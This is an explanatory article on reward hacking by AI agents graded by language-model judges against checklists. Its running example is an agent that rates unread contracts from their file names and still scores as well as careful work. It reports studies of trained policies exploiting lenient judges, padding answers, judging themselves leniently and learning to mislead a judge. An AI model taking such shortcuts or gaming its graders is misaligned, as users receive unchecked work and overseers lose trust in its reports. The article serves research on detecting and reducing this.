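# Reward hacking and shortcuts when a language model checks an agent's multi-step work against a checklist

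## How a language model grades an agent's work against a checklist

In checklist grading, a language model judges an AI agent's work by answering a list of questions about it, usually yes-or-no questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Developers use this method mostly for tasks that no program can grade, such as research reports, document reviews and long customer conversations. Its main weakness is that an agent can earn a "yes" without doing what the question is meant to check.

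An *agent* here is a language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step it either calls a tool, such as a web search or a file reader, or writes a reply. In the paper on *CM2*, a method for training such agents, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) describe this loop formally. The model reasons over everything that has happened so far and chooses an action, and any tool output is added to the history before the next step. The full record of one attempt, with its messages, tool calls and tool results, is the *trajectory*. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the word in nearly the same way, for the full sequence of a model's reasoning and actions. People seldom have time to read hundreds of steps for every attempt, so a language model, called the *judge*, reads them instead.

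The *checklist* (many papers say "rubric") is the set of criteria for one task, and each criterion is an *item*. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, a software library that gathers published checklist methods, define a checklist as a set of yes/no questions, each with an optional weight for its importance. The simplest score is the pass rate, the share of items with a "yes". With weights, the score becomes

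score = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where wᵢ is the weight of item i, and aᵢ is 1 if the judge answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no". Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use this formula in training, and point out that dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between tasks with long and short checklists. Some checklists also allow half credit for a partly met item.

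### An example: 40 contracts

Suppose a purchasing department gives an agent a folder of 40 supplier contracts and asks for a report on the risks in them. The judge receives the report and a five-item checklist.

| Item | Weight | Careful run | Superficial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the report have an entry for each of the 40 contracts? | 3 | yes | yes |
| 2. Does every entry give a risk rating and a reason? | 3 | yes | yes |
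| 3. Does the report cover renewal and termination terms? | 2 | yes | yes |
| 4. Does the report quote the clause behind every high-risk rating? | 1 | yes | no |
| 5. Does the report end with recommendations in order of urgency? | 1 | no | yes |

In the careful run, the agent reads all 40 files to the end. On page 31 of contract 27, it finds a clause that makes the company liable without limit. But it lists its recommendations in the order of the files, so its report fails item 5. In the superficial run, the agent opens nine files and rates the other 31 from their file names and from what supplier contracts usually contain. It rates contract 27 "low risk, standard terms". It rates one unopened contract high-risk because of its title and has no clause to quote, so the report fails item 4.

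The careful run scores (3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.9. The superficial run scores (3 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 1) / 10 = 0.9. Both runs also pass four of the five items. The superficial report may be worse for the purchasing department than no report, because it marks contract 27 as safe.

### Training, evaluation and run time

In reinforcement learning, the score serves as a reward. The model being trained, called the *policy*, attempts the same task several times; Gunjal and colleagues used 16 attempts per prompt. The judge scores every attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make attempts that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. Suppose four contract reviews score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, for an average of 0.65. Both reviews at 0.9 are reinforced equally, even if one is the careful run and the other the superficial run, because the algorithm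 uses only the score.

Evaluation uses the score to compare agents without changing them. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of grading, includes a benchmark of 65 research questions with 931 yes-or-no items, about 14 per question. Master's and PhD students in AI wrote the items and gave each a weight from 1 to 3. Core findings have weight 3 but make up only 14% of the items, so they carry a little under a quarter of the benchmark's total weight. Supporting points and nice-to-have details carry the rest.

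At run time, a grader uses a checklist to decide whether an agent may stop. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, part of the documentation for its agent service, describes a separate grader that inspects the finished product, gives a verdict on each criterion and returns the failures to the agent for revision. The loop ends when every criterion passes or after a maximum number of rounds, three by default. In *Outcomes*, a guide to the same service, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) had an agent write a brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars, with a coverage checklist of seven items. The first draft met five, the second six and the third all seven, after about 13 minutes. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has a lighter version, in which a user states a completion condition and a small model checks it after each turn. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature, and OpenAI advises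 users to define how the agent should validate progress and when it should stop.

### From overall scores to checklists

Early language-model judges mostly gave one overall rating, such as a score from 1 to 10, or a few ratings for broad qualities such as fluency. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that different judges often disagreed on such ratings, and attributed this to subjective criteria combined with rating scales. Breaking the criteria into yes-or-no questions raised average agreement across 12 judge models by 0.45 and made the scores vary less. Unstable ratings do extra harm in training. Zhang and colleagues explain that small random differences between scores can change which attempt in a group ranks higher, and that the algorithm then amplifies the difference when it normalises the scores. Yes-or-no decisions make this less likely, particularly when each item has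 its own pass condition and pointers to evidence, as in Zhang and colleagues' method.

In 2025 checklists moved from evaluation into training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) set the standard that a response should be acceptable if and only if the answer to every item is "yes". The researchers generated checklists for 130,000 user instructions and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting scores. The model improved on all five of their benchmarks, which did not happen with any other source of feedback they tried. In initial experiments, models sometimes produced a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added to every checklist an item, with the maximum weight, that required a direct answer to the request.

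Gunjal and colleagues reported relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test built on medical conversations, compared with training on a direct 1–10 rating. In their best variant, the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, rather than using the weighted formula. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the judge what to look for, and adding up separate answers may matter less.

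The approach has since spread quickly. *Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same checklists both as a training reward and as feedback that helps a model revise its own output. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production models whose developers report using rubric-like criteria in their training or data pipelines.

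The evidence that checklists make judging more accurate is weaker than the evidence that they make it more consistent. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judge models with six ways of writing checklists, applying the checklists only where a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. The checklists made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations when the judge had to pick the better of two responses, but in none when it had to rate a single response on a scale. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions for agents, replaced free-form ratings with a fixed checklist for each question, and the correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. These judges are all language models, and they have yet to be compared with human experts. Judges that agree can still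 be wrong. For example, they could all answer "yes" to item 2 for the superficial contract report.

### Reward hacking, shortcuts, mistakes and lies

*Reward hacking* means raising a score in a way that does not serve its purpose. The overviews that models wrote instead of full responses are a simple example. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares a proxy reward, which training optimises, with a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. The proxy is called unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Over the set of all possible policies, only trivial pairs of rewards have this property, such as pairs in which one reward is constant.

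*Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies a stricter test, under which hacking occurs only if the trained policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. In one of its examples, a traffic simulation, self-driving cars that optimise average speed block a highway's on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps stand still. By this test, the superficial contract review is hacking only if the agent did better before training. The wider definition suits checklists better, because a report with 31 unread contracts fails its purpose regardless of how the agent performed before training.

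A *shortcut* is a course of action that takes less effort and gets an item passed without the work the item is meant to check. Rating 31 contracts from their file names is a shortcut for item 2. In an honest mistake, the agent does the work but gets it wrong, for example by reading page 31 of contract 27 and misunderstanding the clause. To lie deliberately, the agent would have to know that it had not read the 31 contracts and state that it had, in order to make someone believe it. The superficial report need not contain any such statement. It gives ratings and reasons, and readers assume that somebody read the contracts.

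In real cases, it can be hard to tell a mistake from a shortcut. In the run that Nowicki and Bhat describe, the grader rejected the agent's figure for a company's net loss because the agent had cited a news article, and the checklist required an annual or quarterly report filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The agent then cited a press release from the commission's website. It may have confused the two kinds of document, or it may have settled for the first page it found on the right website. Either way, the press release would have passed a checklist item that asked only for a page from that website.

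Most theories of reward hacking don't depend on what the agent intends. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) requires only that an agent behave as if it were maximising a certain objective. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) measures how far an evaluator overestimates a piece of work, and treats intention-based definitions of deception as a separate line of research. "Cheating" is a narrower term than reward hacking or deception in these senses. UK AISI, which monitored models that nobody had specifically prompted to cheat, counts an action as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule, and the contract task has no rule against guessing.

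### When a shortcut pays

A shortcut benefits an agent when the checklist item is only a proxy for the real goal, the judge has access to only part of the work, and appearing to do the work takes less effort than doing it.

Almost every item stands for more than its wording covers. Item 2 requires a rating and a reason, but the department wants the rating to be correct. Shan and Shao describe policies that learn to repeat a rubric's keywords, for instance by stating that they have ensured safety, without doing the reasoning behind them. Adding items helps, but Wang and Huang prove that in their model some distortion always remains. They assume that work has N dimensions of quality, that the evaluation measures only K, and that the agent divides limited effort among all N. The agent gives an unmeasured dimension the weight (1 − λ)w, where w is its true importance and λ, between 0 and 1, is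 the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour. A measured dimension gets an additional λr, where r is its weight in the evaluation.

Suppose accuracy of the ratings and completeness of the table are equally important (w = 1 for both), but the evaluation measures only completeness (r = 1). With λ = 0.5, the agent acts as if completeness had weight 1 and accuracy 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into completeness and 20% into accuracy, where an even split would be best. Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow with the number of tools, because tools also interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and each pair can go wrong in its own way. Unless the resources for evaluation grow as fast as the number of pairs, the measured share of quality shrinks toward zero. The theorem gives the direction of the distortion, but its size in a real system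 depends on λ, which one would have to estimate by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

How much a judge can catch depends on what it can see. A judge that sees only the agent's report cannot check whether the agent opened nine files. The trajectory would show this, but the judge would need the contract itself to check the clause on page 31. Lang and colleagues study the general case, with human evaluators who observe part of what happens. They prove that training on such feedback favours the policy whose work looks best to the evaluator, which may not be the policy whose work is best. In one of their examples, a run that conceals a failure gets a higher rating than one that shows it. Deployed judges differ widely in what they can see. The model that checks completion conditions in Claude Code sees only the conversation and, as Anthropic notes, cannot run commands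 or read files. The grader in Anthropic's agent service has the same tools as the agent and can open the sources.

Cost is the remaining condition. It covers whatever the agent gives up, such as steps from a limited budget or the risk that a long attempt breaks off before the report exists. Let R be the reward for an item, p the probability that the judge passes it and c the cost of a course of action. The shortcut pays if

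p(shortcut) × R − c(shortcut) > p(work) × R − c(work)

In this example with invented numbers, passing item 2 adds R = 0.3 to the score. If the agent reads the remaining 31 contracts, it passes with probability 0.95, and a deduction of 0.10 for the reading leaves an expected net score of 0.285 − 0.10 = 0.185. If it guesses, it passes with probability 0.90 and the deduction is 0.01, which leaves 0.27 − 0.01 = 0.26, so guessing scores higher. If the judge compared a few ratings with the contracts and passed guessed ratings only 40% of the time, guessing would leave 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11, and reading would score higher. The two options score the same when guesses pass with probability 0.65.

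Doing this calculation one item at a time can make honest work look less competitive than it is, because reading a contract helps with several items at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) analyse this effect in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, using the example of a student who has a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, while cheating on the test and copying the homework raise one mark each. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points' worth of progress to each mark, and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 to one mark. Matching the progress from an hour of study then takes 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 hours of dishonest effort, and the teacher can choose weights under which the student only studies. If cheating and copying add 5 instead, matching it takes 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of an hour, and no choice of weights makes the student study. Language models can produce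 plausible sentences with very little effort, so a checklist that sentences alone can satisfy is likely to resemble the second case.

A stricter pass mark does not remove the incentive to manipulate either. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models agents who choose between manipulation and real improvement. In this model, moving the threshold changes which agents choose manipulation, but the overall pattern depends on how much effort each option takes and how effective it is. Agents just short of the threshold prefer the option that takes little effort but has an uncertain result. In the contract example, both reports would still pass if the pass mark rose from 0.8 to 0.9.

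## How checklist answers become a reward, and what partial credit encourages

A weighted total is enough to grade a finished report, but an agent in training also has to learn which of its steps contributed to the total. The rules for dividing credit among those steps affect which shortcuts are rewarded. CM2, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, specifies each part of this process in detail. Its training tasks are conversations with a user. Each *turn* starts with a user message, ends with the agent's reply, and can include any number of steps in between. Each turn also has its own checklist.

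### What an item contains

One sample item comes from a conversation about paying for a van. The payment is above the user's $500 target, so the agent should suggest something cheaper and leave out the caption and hashtags it would otherwise write.

| Field | In the sample item | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A snippet from the recorded reply, with its turn and step | Shows the judge what meeting the item looked like |
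| Focus | The final reply | Tells the judge where to look |
| Question | Does the agent propose cheaper options or adjustments instead of writing a caption? | Gets a yes-or-no answer |
| Pass condition | The reply offers at least one way to lower the cost and contains no caption or hashtags | Defines "yes" |
| Failure examples | A caption despite the high payment; no alternatives | Defines clear cases of "no" |
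| Strictness | True | Ends the attempt if the item fails |
| Dependency | Item D1 | Names what the agent must achieve first |
| Weight | 0.2 | Sets the item's share of the turn's total of 1 |

The judge may answer "yes" only if the part named under "focus" exists, the pass condition is fully met, and none of the failure examples applies.

In CM2, a prerequisite always concerns a tool's response, so an item about the reply can require that a search has already returned the facts. Without such links, a weighted sum can reward an item even when what it depends on has failed. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, give the example of credit for using evidence when the facts themselves are wrong. With strict prerequisites, though, a judge that wrongly fails a prerequisite also removes the reward for any item that depends on it.

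### When an item pays

After every step, the judge receives the conversation so far and marks each item of the current turn as met or unmet. For item c in turn t, the reward at step s is

r(t, s, c) = 1 if all prerequisites of c were met before step s, c was unmet before step s, and c is met after it; otherwise 0.

An item pays only when it switches from unmet to met, so repeating the same work earns nothing more. The reward for the whole attempt is

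R = (1/L) × Σₜ Σₛ Σ꜀ w(t, c) × r(t, s, c)

where L is the number of turns and w(t, c) is the item's weight.

Suppose the purchasing department asks the agent how much liability the company has under contract 27. The checklist for this turn has three items, and the table shows the reward for each of three attempts.

| Item | Weight | Prerequisite | Opens the contract, answers correctly | Guesses, happens to be right | Opens the contract, misreads it |
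|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Did a tool return the text of contract 27? | 0.3 | none | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B. Does the reply state that liability is unlimited? | 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C. Does the reply recommend a next step? | 0.2 | none | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Under a plain weighted sum, the lucky guess would earn 0.7 and the honest misreading 0.5. The prerequisite reverses that order, but it only checks that the text arrived, so an agent that opened the contract, ignored it and guessed correctly would still earn the full 1.0.

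The group's average is 0.57, so the attempts get +0.43, −0.37 and −0.07 relative to it, and training reinforces only the first. Groups are larger in practice. Zhang and colleagues settled on 48 attempts per conversation, partly so that enough attempts reach the later turns.

An attempt reaches the next turn only if it has met every strict item by the end of the current one. The user's messages come from a recorded conversation, so the next message may make no sense after a critical failure. If item A is strict, the guessing agent's attempt ends here. Read literally, the formula divides by the number of turns in the attempt, so an attempt that ends early could outscore one that gets further. For example, an attempt that fails only a strict item worth 0.2 in its first turn would score 0.8, while one that earns 1.0 in the first turn and 0.4 in the second would score 0.7. Counting unreached turns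 as zero would fix this.

### Credit for the whole attempt, a turn or a step

The same checklist answers can be turned into rewards at different levels of detail. With trajectory-level credit, every step of an attempt shares the attempt's total reward. Turn-level credit compares each turn with the same turn in other attempts. With step-level credit, when the agent meets a checklist item, the step that met it gets credit, and so do earlier steps at which the item's prerequisites were already in place, since those steps may have prepared the result.

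Zhang and colleagues trained agents with all three kinds of credit. At first, reward on held-out conversations rose fastest with step-level credit and slowest with trajectory-level credit. Later, training with the two finer kinds collapsed, while training with trajectory-level credit stayed more stable and kept improving. CM2 therefore uses detailed checklist items but assigns credit to whole attempts.

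The researchers attribute the collapse to noise from the judge and the environment. Suppose the judge gets one item of weight 0.2 wrong in a five-turn conversation. The error changes the whole attempt's reward by 0.2 / 5 = 0.04 under trajectory-level credit, but changes that turn's reward by the full 0.2 under turn-level credit. Normalisation can then amplify the error. If they are right, the collapse came from measurement error rather than reward hacking, although the reward curves alone are not enough to establish the cause.

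Coarse credit is also noisy. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) analyses how routine turns add random variation to a trajectory-level training signal without adding information about what worked. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine the benefits of coarse and step-level credit. It gives a step's own credit more influence when differences in outcome come from the chosen action, and less when they come from later events. This improved results with three base models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks.

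In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained research agents with turn-level credit added to the score for the final report. A web page earned credit for an item only if it added support that earlier pages had not provided. Over 200 training steps, the combination scored 3.5 points higher across four benchmarks than training on the final score alone. Removing the record of earlier support lowered scores by 3.0 points on average over three benchmarks, which suggests that rewarding the same evidence repeatedly is a problem. Finer credit can evidently work when combined with a score for the whole attempt, at least over a run of this length.

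### Evidence that the agents improved

Zhang and colleagues compared CM2's checklist training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate recorded conversations. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used the same set of about 8,000 conversations. Checklist training scored about 8 points higher on τ²-Bench, a test of customer service in airlines, retail and telecoms. It scored about 10 points higher on the multi-turn part of BFCL-V4, a test of tool calling, and more than 12 points higher on ToolSandbox, where tools keep track of changes that the agent makes.

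None of these benchmarks uses the training checklists, so an agent that had learned only how to get high scores from the judge would have been unlikely to improve on them. The trained model outscored its judge, a 30-billion-parameter model, on BFCL-V4 and ToolSandbox, but scored below it on τ²-Bench, where conversations can be several times longer than those in training. These results are good evidence that checklist rewards can teach useful skills, but they don't show how much of the training reward came from shortcuts.

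### Recorded conversations and simulated tools

CM2's checklists describe work that another agent has already done. GPT-5 writes the items from each recorded conversation, for about $0.10 per conversation. Its instructions allow other procedures that produce the same verifiable result and exclude the recorded agent's failed attempts from the checklist.

This method makes it easy to notice when an agent omits a recorded tool call, because checklist items can specify the call and its result. It is weaker against shortcuts that the recorded agent had no occasion to take, since only the failure examples might cover them. The recording may also contain a shortcut. If the recorded agent opened only nine of 40 contracts, the checklist might require only those nine, and every agent trained on it would learn that nine are enough. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by filtering 310,000 synthetic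 conversations down to 30,000, using GPT-5 to reject those with reasoning errors.

The tools in training are simulated as well. If a call exactly matches one in the recording, the simulator returns the recorded response. For any other call, a language model invents a response that fits examples from the same conversation. This allowed training with more than 5,000 tools without building them, but there is no real system behind the responses. When an agent makes a booking, the judge can compare the agent's report with the simulated confirmation, whereas a run-time check can require evidence from the booking system itself. Because the simulator has access to the recorded results, it could also return the right facts in answer to a careless query, and the agent would have little reason to learn to write careful ones.

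### Why an average lets an agent skip the hard item

Suppose a checklist for the contract review has ten items of equal weight. Nine cover features that anyone can see in the report, and the tenth covers whether every risk rating agrees with the contract. An agent that skips the tenth item can spend all its steps on the other nine, and it passes each with probability 0.95. An agent that works on all ten has fewer steps for the nine easy items, and it passes each with probability 0.88 and the hard one with probability 0.5.

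| Scoring rule | Skips the hard item | Works on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the items | 9 × 0.95 / 10 = 0.855 | (9 × 0.88 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.842 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0.88⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 0.16 |

With averaging, skipping the only item that protects the department gives the higher expected score. Under all-or-nothing scoring, which pays 1 if the agent meets every item and 0 otherwise, skipping earns nothing. (The last figure assumes that the items pass or fail independently.)

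*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive in medical advice. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how a weighted-sum reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. After training on this reward, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of detailed criteria it was trained on, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right.

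The researchers then kept the wording of the items and changed only the scoring. They sorted each checklist into two to five groups, and a group earned credit only if the answer met every item in it. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Tripling the weight of critical items did not help; the score was 25.3. Even the grouped version scored far below the untrained model, probably in part because an agent can still make up for failing one group by passing another.

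### What all-or-nothing scoring costs

All-or-nothing scoring often gives every attempt in a group the same reward, which leaves the algorithm nothing to reinforce. If an agent passes each of ten items with probability 0.8, independently, it meets all ten in about 11% of attempts, and there is a 40% chance that none of eight attempts succeeds. If the probability per item is 0.6, that chance rises to 95%. Averaging the item scores would still give an attempt that meets seven items a higher reward than one that meets four. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes the same case for partial credit early in training, when nearly all attempts are imperfect.

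Losing this information may do less damage in practice than one would expect from these figures. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each medical checklist into a single pass-or-fail judgment, about two thirds of the groups received identical rewards. The trained model still scored 36.9 on the physicians' criteria, against 36.8 for the paper's main method, which rewrites the groups as short descriptions of good and bad answers. It scored 1.5 points lower than the main method on the detailed criteria.

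*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the scoring rules directly by training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. The test counted a response as successful only if it met every item. The model succeeded 51.4% of the time before this training, 53.6% after training on the fraction of items met, and 58.1% after all-or-nothing training. The test gives an advantage to the all-or-nothing reward because it uses the same standard. The model also succeeded about half the time before training, so it probably had many successes to learn from. In one category, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, the fractional reward did better, at 64.4% against 56.4%.

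The researchers also tried an equal mix of the two rewards and reported an average of 55.7%. But the three category scores they list for the mix average 52.8%, so it is unclear whether mixing helped.

All-or-nothing scoring removes the reason to leave an item unmet, but it increases the gain from deceiving the judge. In the ten-item example, suppose the agent guesses the risk ratings and the judge passes the guesses 60% of the time. The expected all-or-nothing reward is 0.95⁹ × 0.6 ≈ 0.38, more than twice the 0.16 for real work. Guessing earns more than real work whenever the judge accepts more than about a quarter of the guesses. In early experiments, He and colleagues found that their model learned to mislead the judge. They fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts and added two items to every checklist to catch the behaviour.

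### The trade-off in Soft-RLVR

Soft-RLVR, a method from May 2026, trains on the fraction of checklist items that a judge marks as met. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses it to work out when partial credit helps. Its example is a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris, without the word "travel". A response that meets two of these three requirements gets 2/3, although it fails the request as a whole. The *relaxation gap*, Δ, is the true fraction of items met minus strict success, here 2/3 − 0.

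Averaging reduces the effect of random errors. If the judge's errors on K items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), or 0.025 for ten items. Partial credit also adds a bias, however, and more items do not remove it. For a response that fails the request, Dash and colleagues prove that averaged items give a more accurate training signal than one overall verdict if

(1 − q′ + α′Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

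Here q is the share of failing responses that the overall verdict correctly rejects. For individual checklist items, p′ is the share of met items that the judge correctly passes, q′ is the share of unmet items that it correctly rejects, and α′ = p′ + q′ − 1.

For a 20-billion-parameter judge, the researchers measured q = 0.662, q′ = 0.717 and α′ = 0.590. For a response that meets one item out of three, these values give 0.31 on the left and 0.34 on the right, so averaging is better. For a response that meets two out of three, the left side rises to 0.54, so averaging is worse. A longer checklist with the same gap would not help, because the squared term alone is 0.46. Partial credit is thus most misleading for nearly complete work, such as that of an agent that skips only the hardest item.

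The experiments used instructions that a program can check, which allowed exact evaluation. The reward for training the 7-billion-parameter model still came from a language-model judge.

| Training reward | Score with 20-billion-parameter judge | Score with 120-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| Average of checklist items | 84.2 | 85.0 |
| One overall verdict | 80.8 | 85.6 |

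Averaging helped with the weaker judge, but the advantage disappeared with the stronger one. The quality of the checklist mattered more. With the smaller judge and a shorter training run, the score was 75.1 with checklists written by the untrained model, 82.4 with checklists written by the stronger model DeepSeek R1, and 85.9 with the true list of constraints. These experiments compared averaging with a single overall verdict, so they do not show how all-or-nothing scoring of the same items would have performed.

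One compromise, a variant of Dash and colleagues' method, gives a reward of 1 when every item is met and otherwise scales down the fraction of items met. With a scale of 0.5, meeting nine items out of ten would give 0.45 instead of 0.9, so meeting the tenth would add more reward than the other nine combined. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead withholds the reward for additional items when an essential one fails.

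The same variant uses a single model as both agent and judge, so the model can also raise its score by judging its own answers more leniently. Without safeguards, it did become more lenient, and over 400 training steps its score on the program-checked test fell from 73.9 to 55.1.

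## How training raises checklist scores without improving the work

A policy can learn to write answers that benefit from a judge's mistakes, even when the judge stays fixed during training and so cannot grow more lenient. Detecting this requires grading the same answers again, more accurately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and separates two causes of inflated scores: judges that pass items they should fail, and checklists that omit much of what makes an answer good.

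### One set of answers, two gradings

The team at Scale AI, a data company, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own weighted checklist. In each field, they trained the model twice with identical settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. At regular checkpoints, a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same checklists. Training did not use the panel's grades. If the training judge's score rises and the panel's does not, the difference must come from the judge, because the questions, answers, checklist items and weights are the same.

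Before training, the researchers compared both judges with the panel's majority verdict on the original model's answers.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong passes, medicine | Wrong passes, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The last two columns give wrong passes as a share of all verdicts. Both judges wrongly pass items more often than they wrongly fail them, and a policy can exploit only the wrong passes.

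The panel is a strong second opinion, but it can also be wrong. On answers that medical and science experts had graded by hand, each panel member and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with the experts. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, close enough that someone choosing a judge by this test alone might have picked it because it was cheaper.

### The exploitation rate

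A rising score can reflect better answers, more judge errors or both. To tell them apart, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at items that the policy had just learned to pass. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and calculated

exploitation rate = Σ (w × N × J) / Σ (w × N)

The sums run over all items of all test questions, and w is an item's weight. N is 1 if the training judge passes the item now but failed it at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the item now, and 0 otherwise.

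Suppose a test contains only these five items:

| Item | Weight | Training judge, before and now | Panel members rejecting it | Newly passed weight | Of which rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | no, yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | no, yes | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | no, yes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | no, yes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 3 | yes, yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The exploitation rate is (3 + 1) / (3 + 2 + 2 + 1) = 50%. Item C does not count as exploited because one panel member accepts it, so the measure tends to underestimate exploitation. The calculation excludes item E because the judge had already passed it.

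With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the policy's newly earned credit was credit that no panel member would have given. With the strong judge, the rate showed no upward trend, staying at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, wrote better answers by the panel's standard, but their exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

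The starting level is weak evidence of learned behaviour, because after 25 steps the policy has barely changed and the judge's ordinary errors account for most of that level. Part of the rise could also come from chance errors, which make up a larger share of the items that switch from "no" to "yes" when real improvement slows. But chance errors would not push the total score steadily upward, and the weak judge's score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. Training on the weak judge's verdicts improved the answers for a while and then stopped improving them. In medicine, the panel's score went from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and was 0.36 at step 450.

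The researchers saw the same pattern when they tested the medical policies outside the experiment, on 1,000 HealthBench conversations with checklists written by physicians and GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The researchers describe this loss as a quarter of the earlier gain, but their listed scores give about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

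Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), also mostly at Scale AI, found a steeper decline with a different model. In *Rubric Dropout*, they trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers every 20 steps. On the harder part of HealthBench, the second judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the second judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. If the second judge were only stricter, its scores would be lower throughout training, but they would not fall while the training judge's scores rose. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

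Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving a random part of each checklist out of the reward at every step, so that no shortcut would reliably raise the reward. With about half the items left out, the second judge's average score late in training was 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% when the full checklist was used. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, but it fell 21.5 points with the full checklist.

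### Three kinds of judge error

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge passed an item and the whole panel rejected it. A language model explained each error in one sentence, and another model sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size. The examples below are invented and use the contract review.

| Error | Share | What the item requires | What the judge accepts |
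|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound item | 36.0% | A risk rating and a reason for every contract | Ratings for all 40 contracts, with reasons for only some |
| The judge fills in content that the answer leaves unstated | 34.6% | A statement that liability under contract 27 is unlimited | "The liability terms in contract 27 deserve close attention" |
| The judge accepts something related in place of the precise claim | 29.4% | The correct notice period for ending contract 12 | A paragraph on the importance of notice periods |

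In nearly all errors of the first kind, the item had two or more conditions and the answer met only some of them; few involved a list that was too short. In about half the errors of the second kind, the answer made the main claim but left out a required explanation, contrast or qualification. In most errors of the third kind, the answer matched the item only on its general topic.

The judge's instructions already required every part of an item to be met before it passed. More than a third of the judge's wrong passes broke that rule, so a stricter instruction may do little. Splitting compound items into single conditions would be more promising, because the judge would assess each condition separately. Splitting would not help with the other two kinds of wrong passes.

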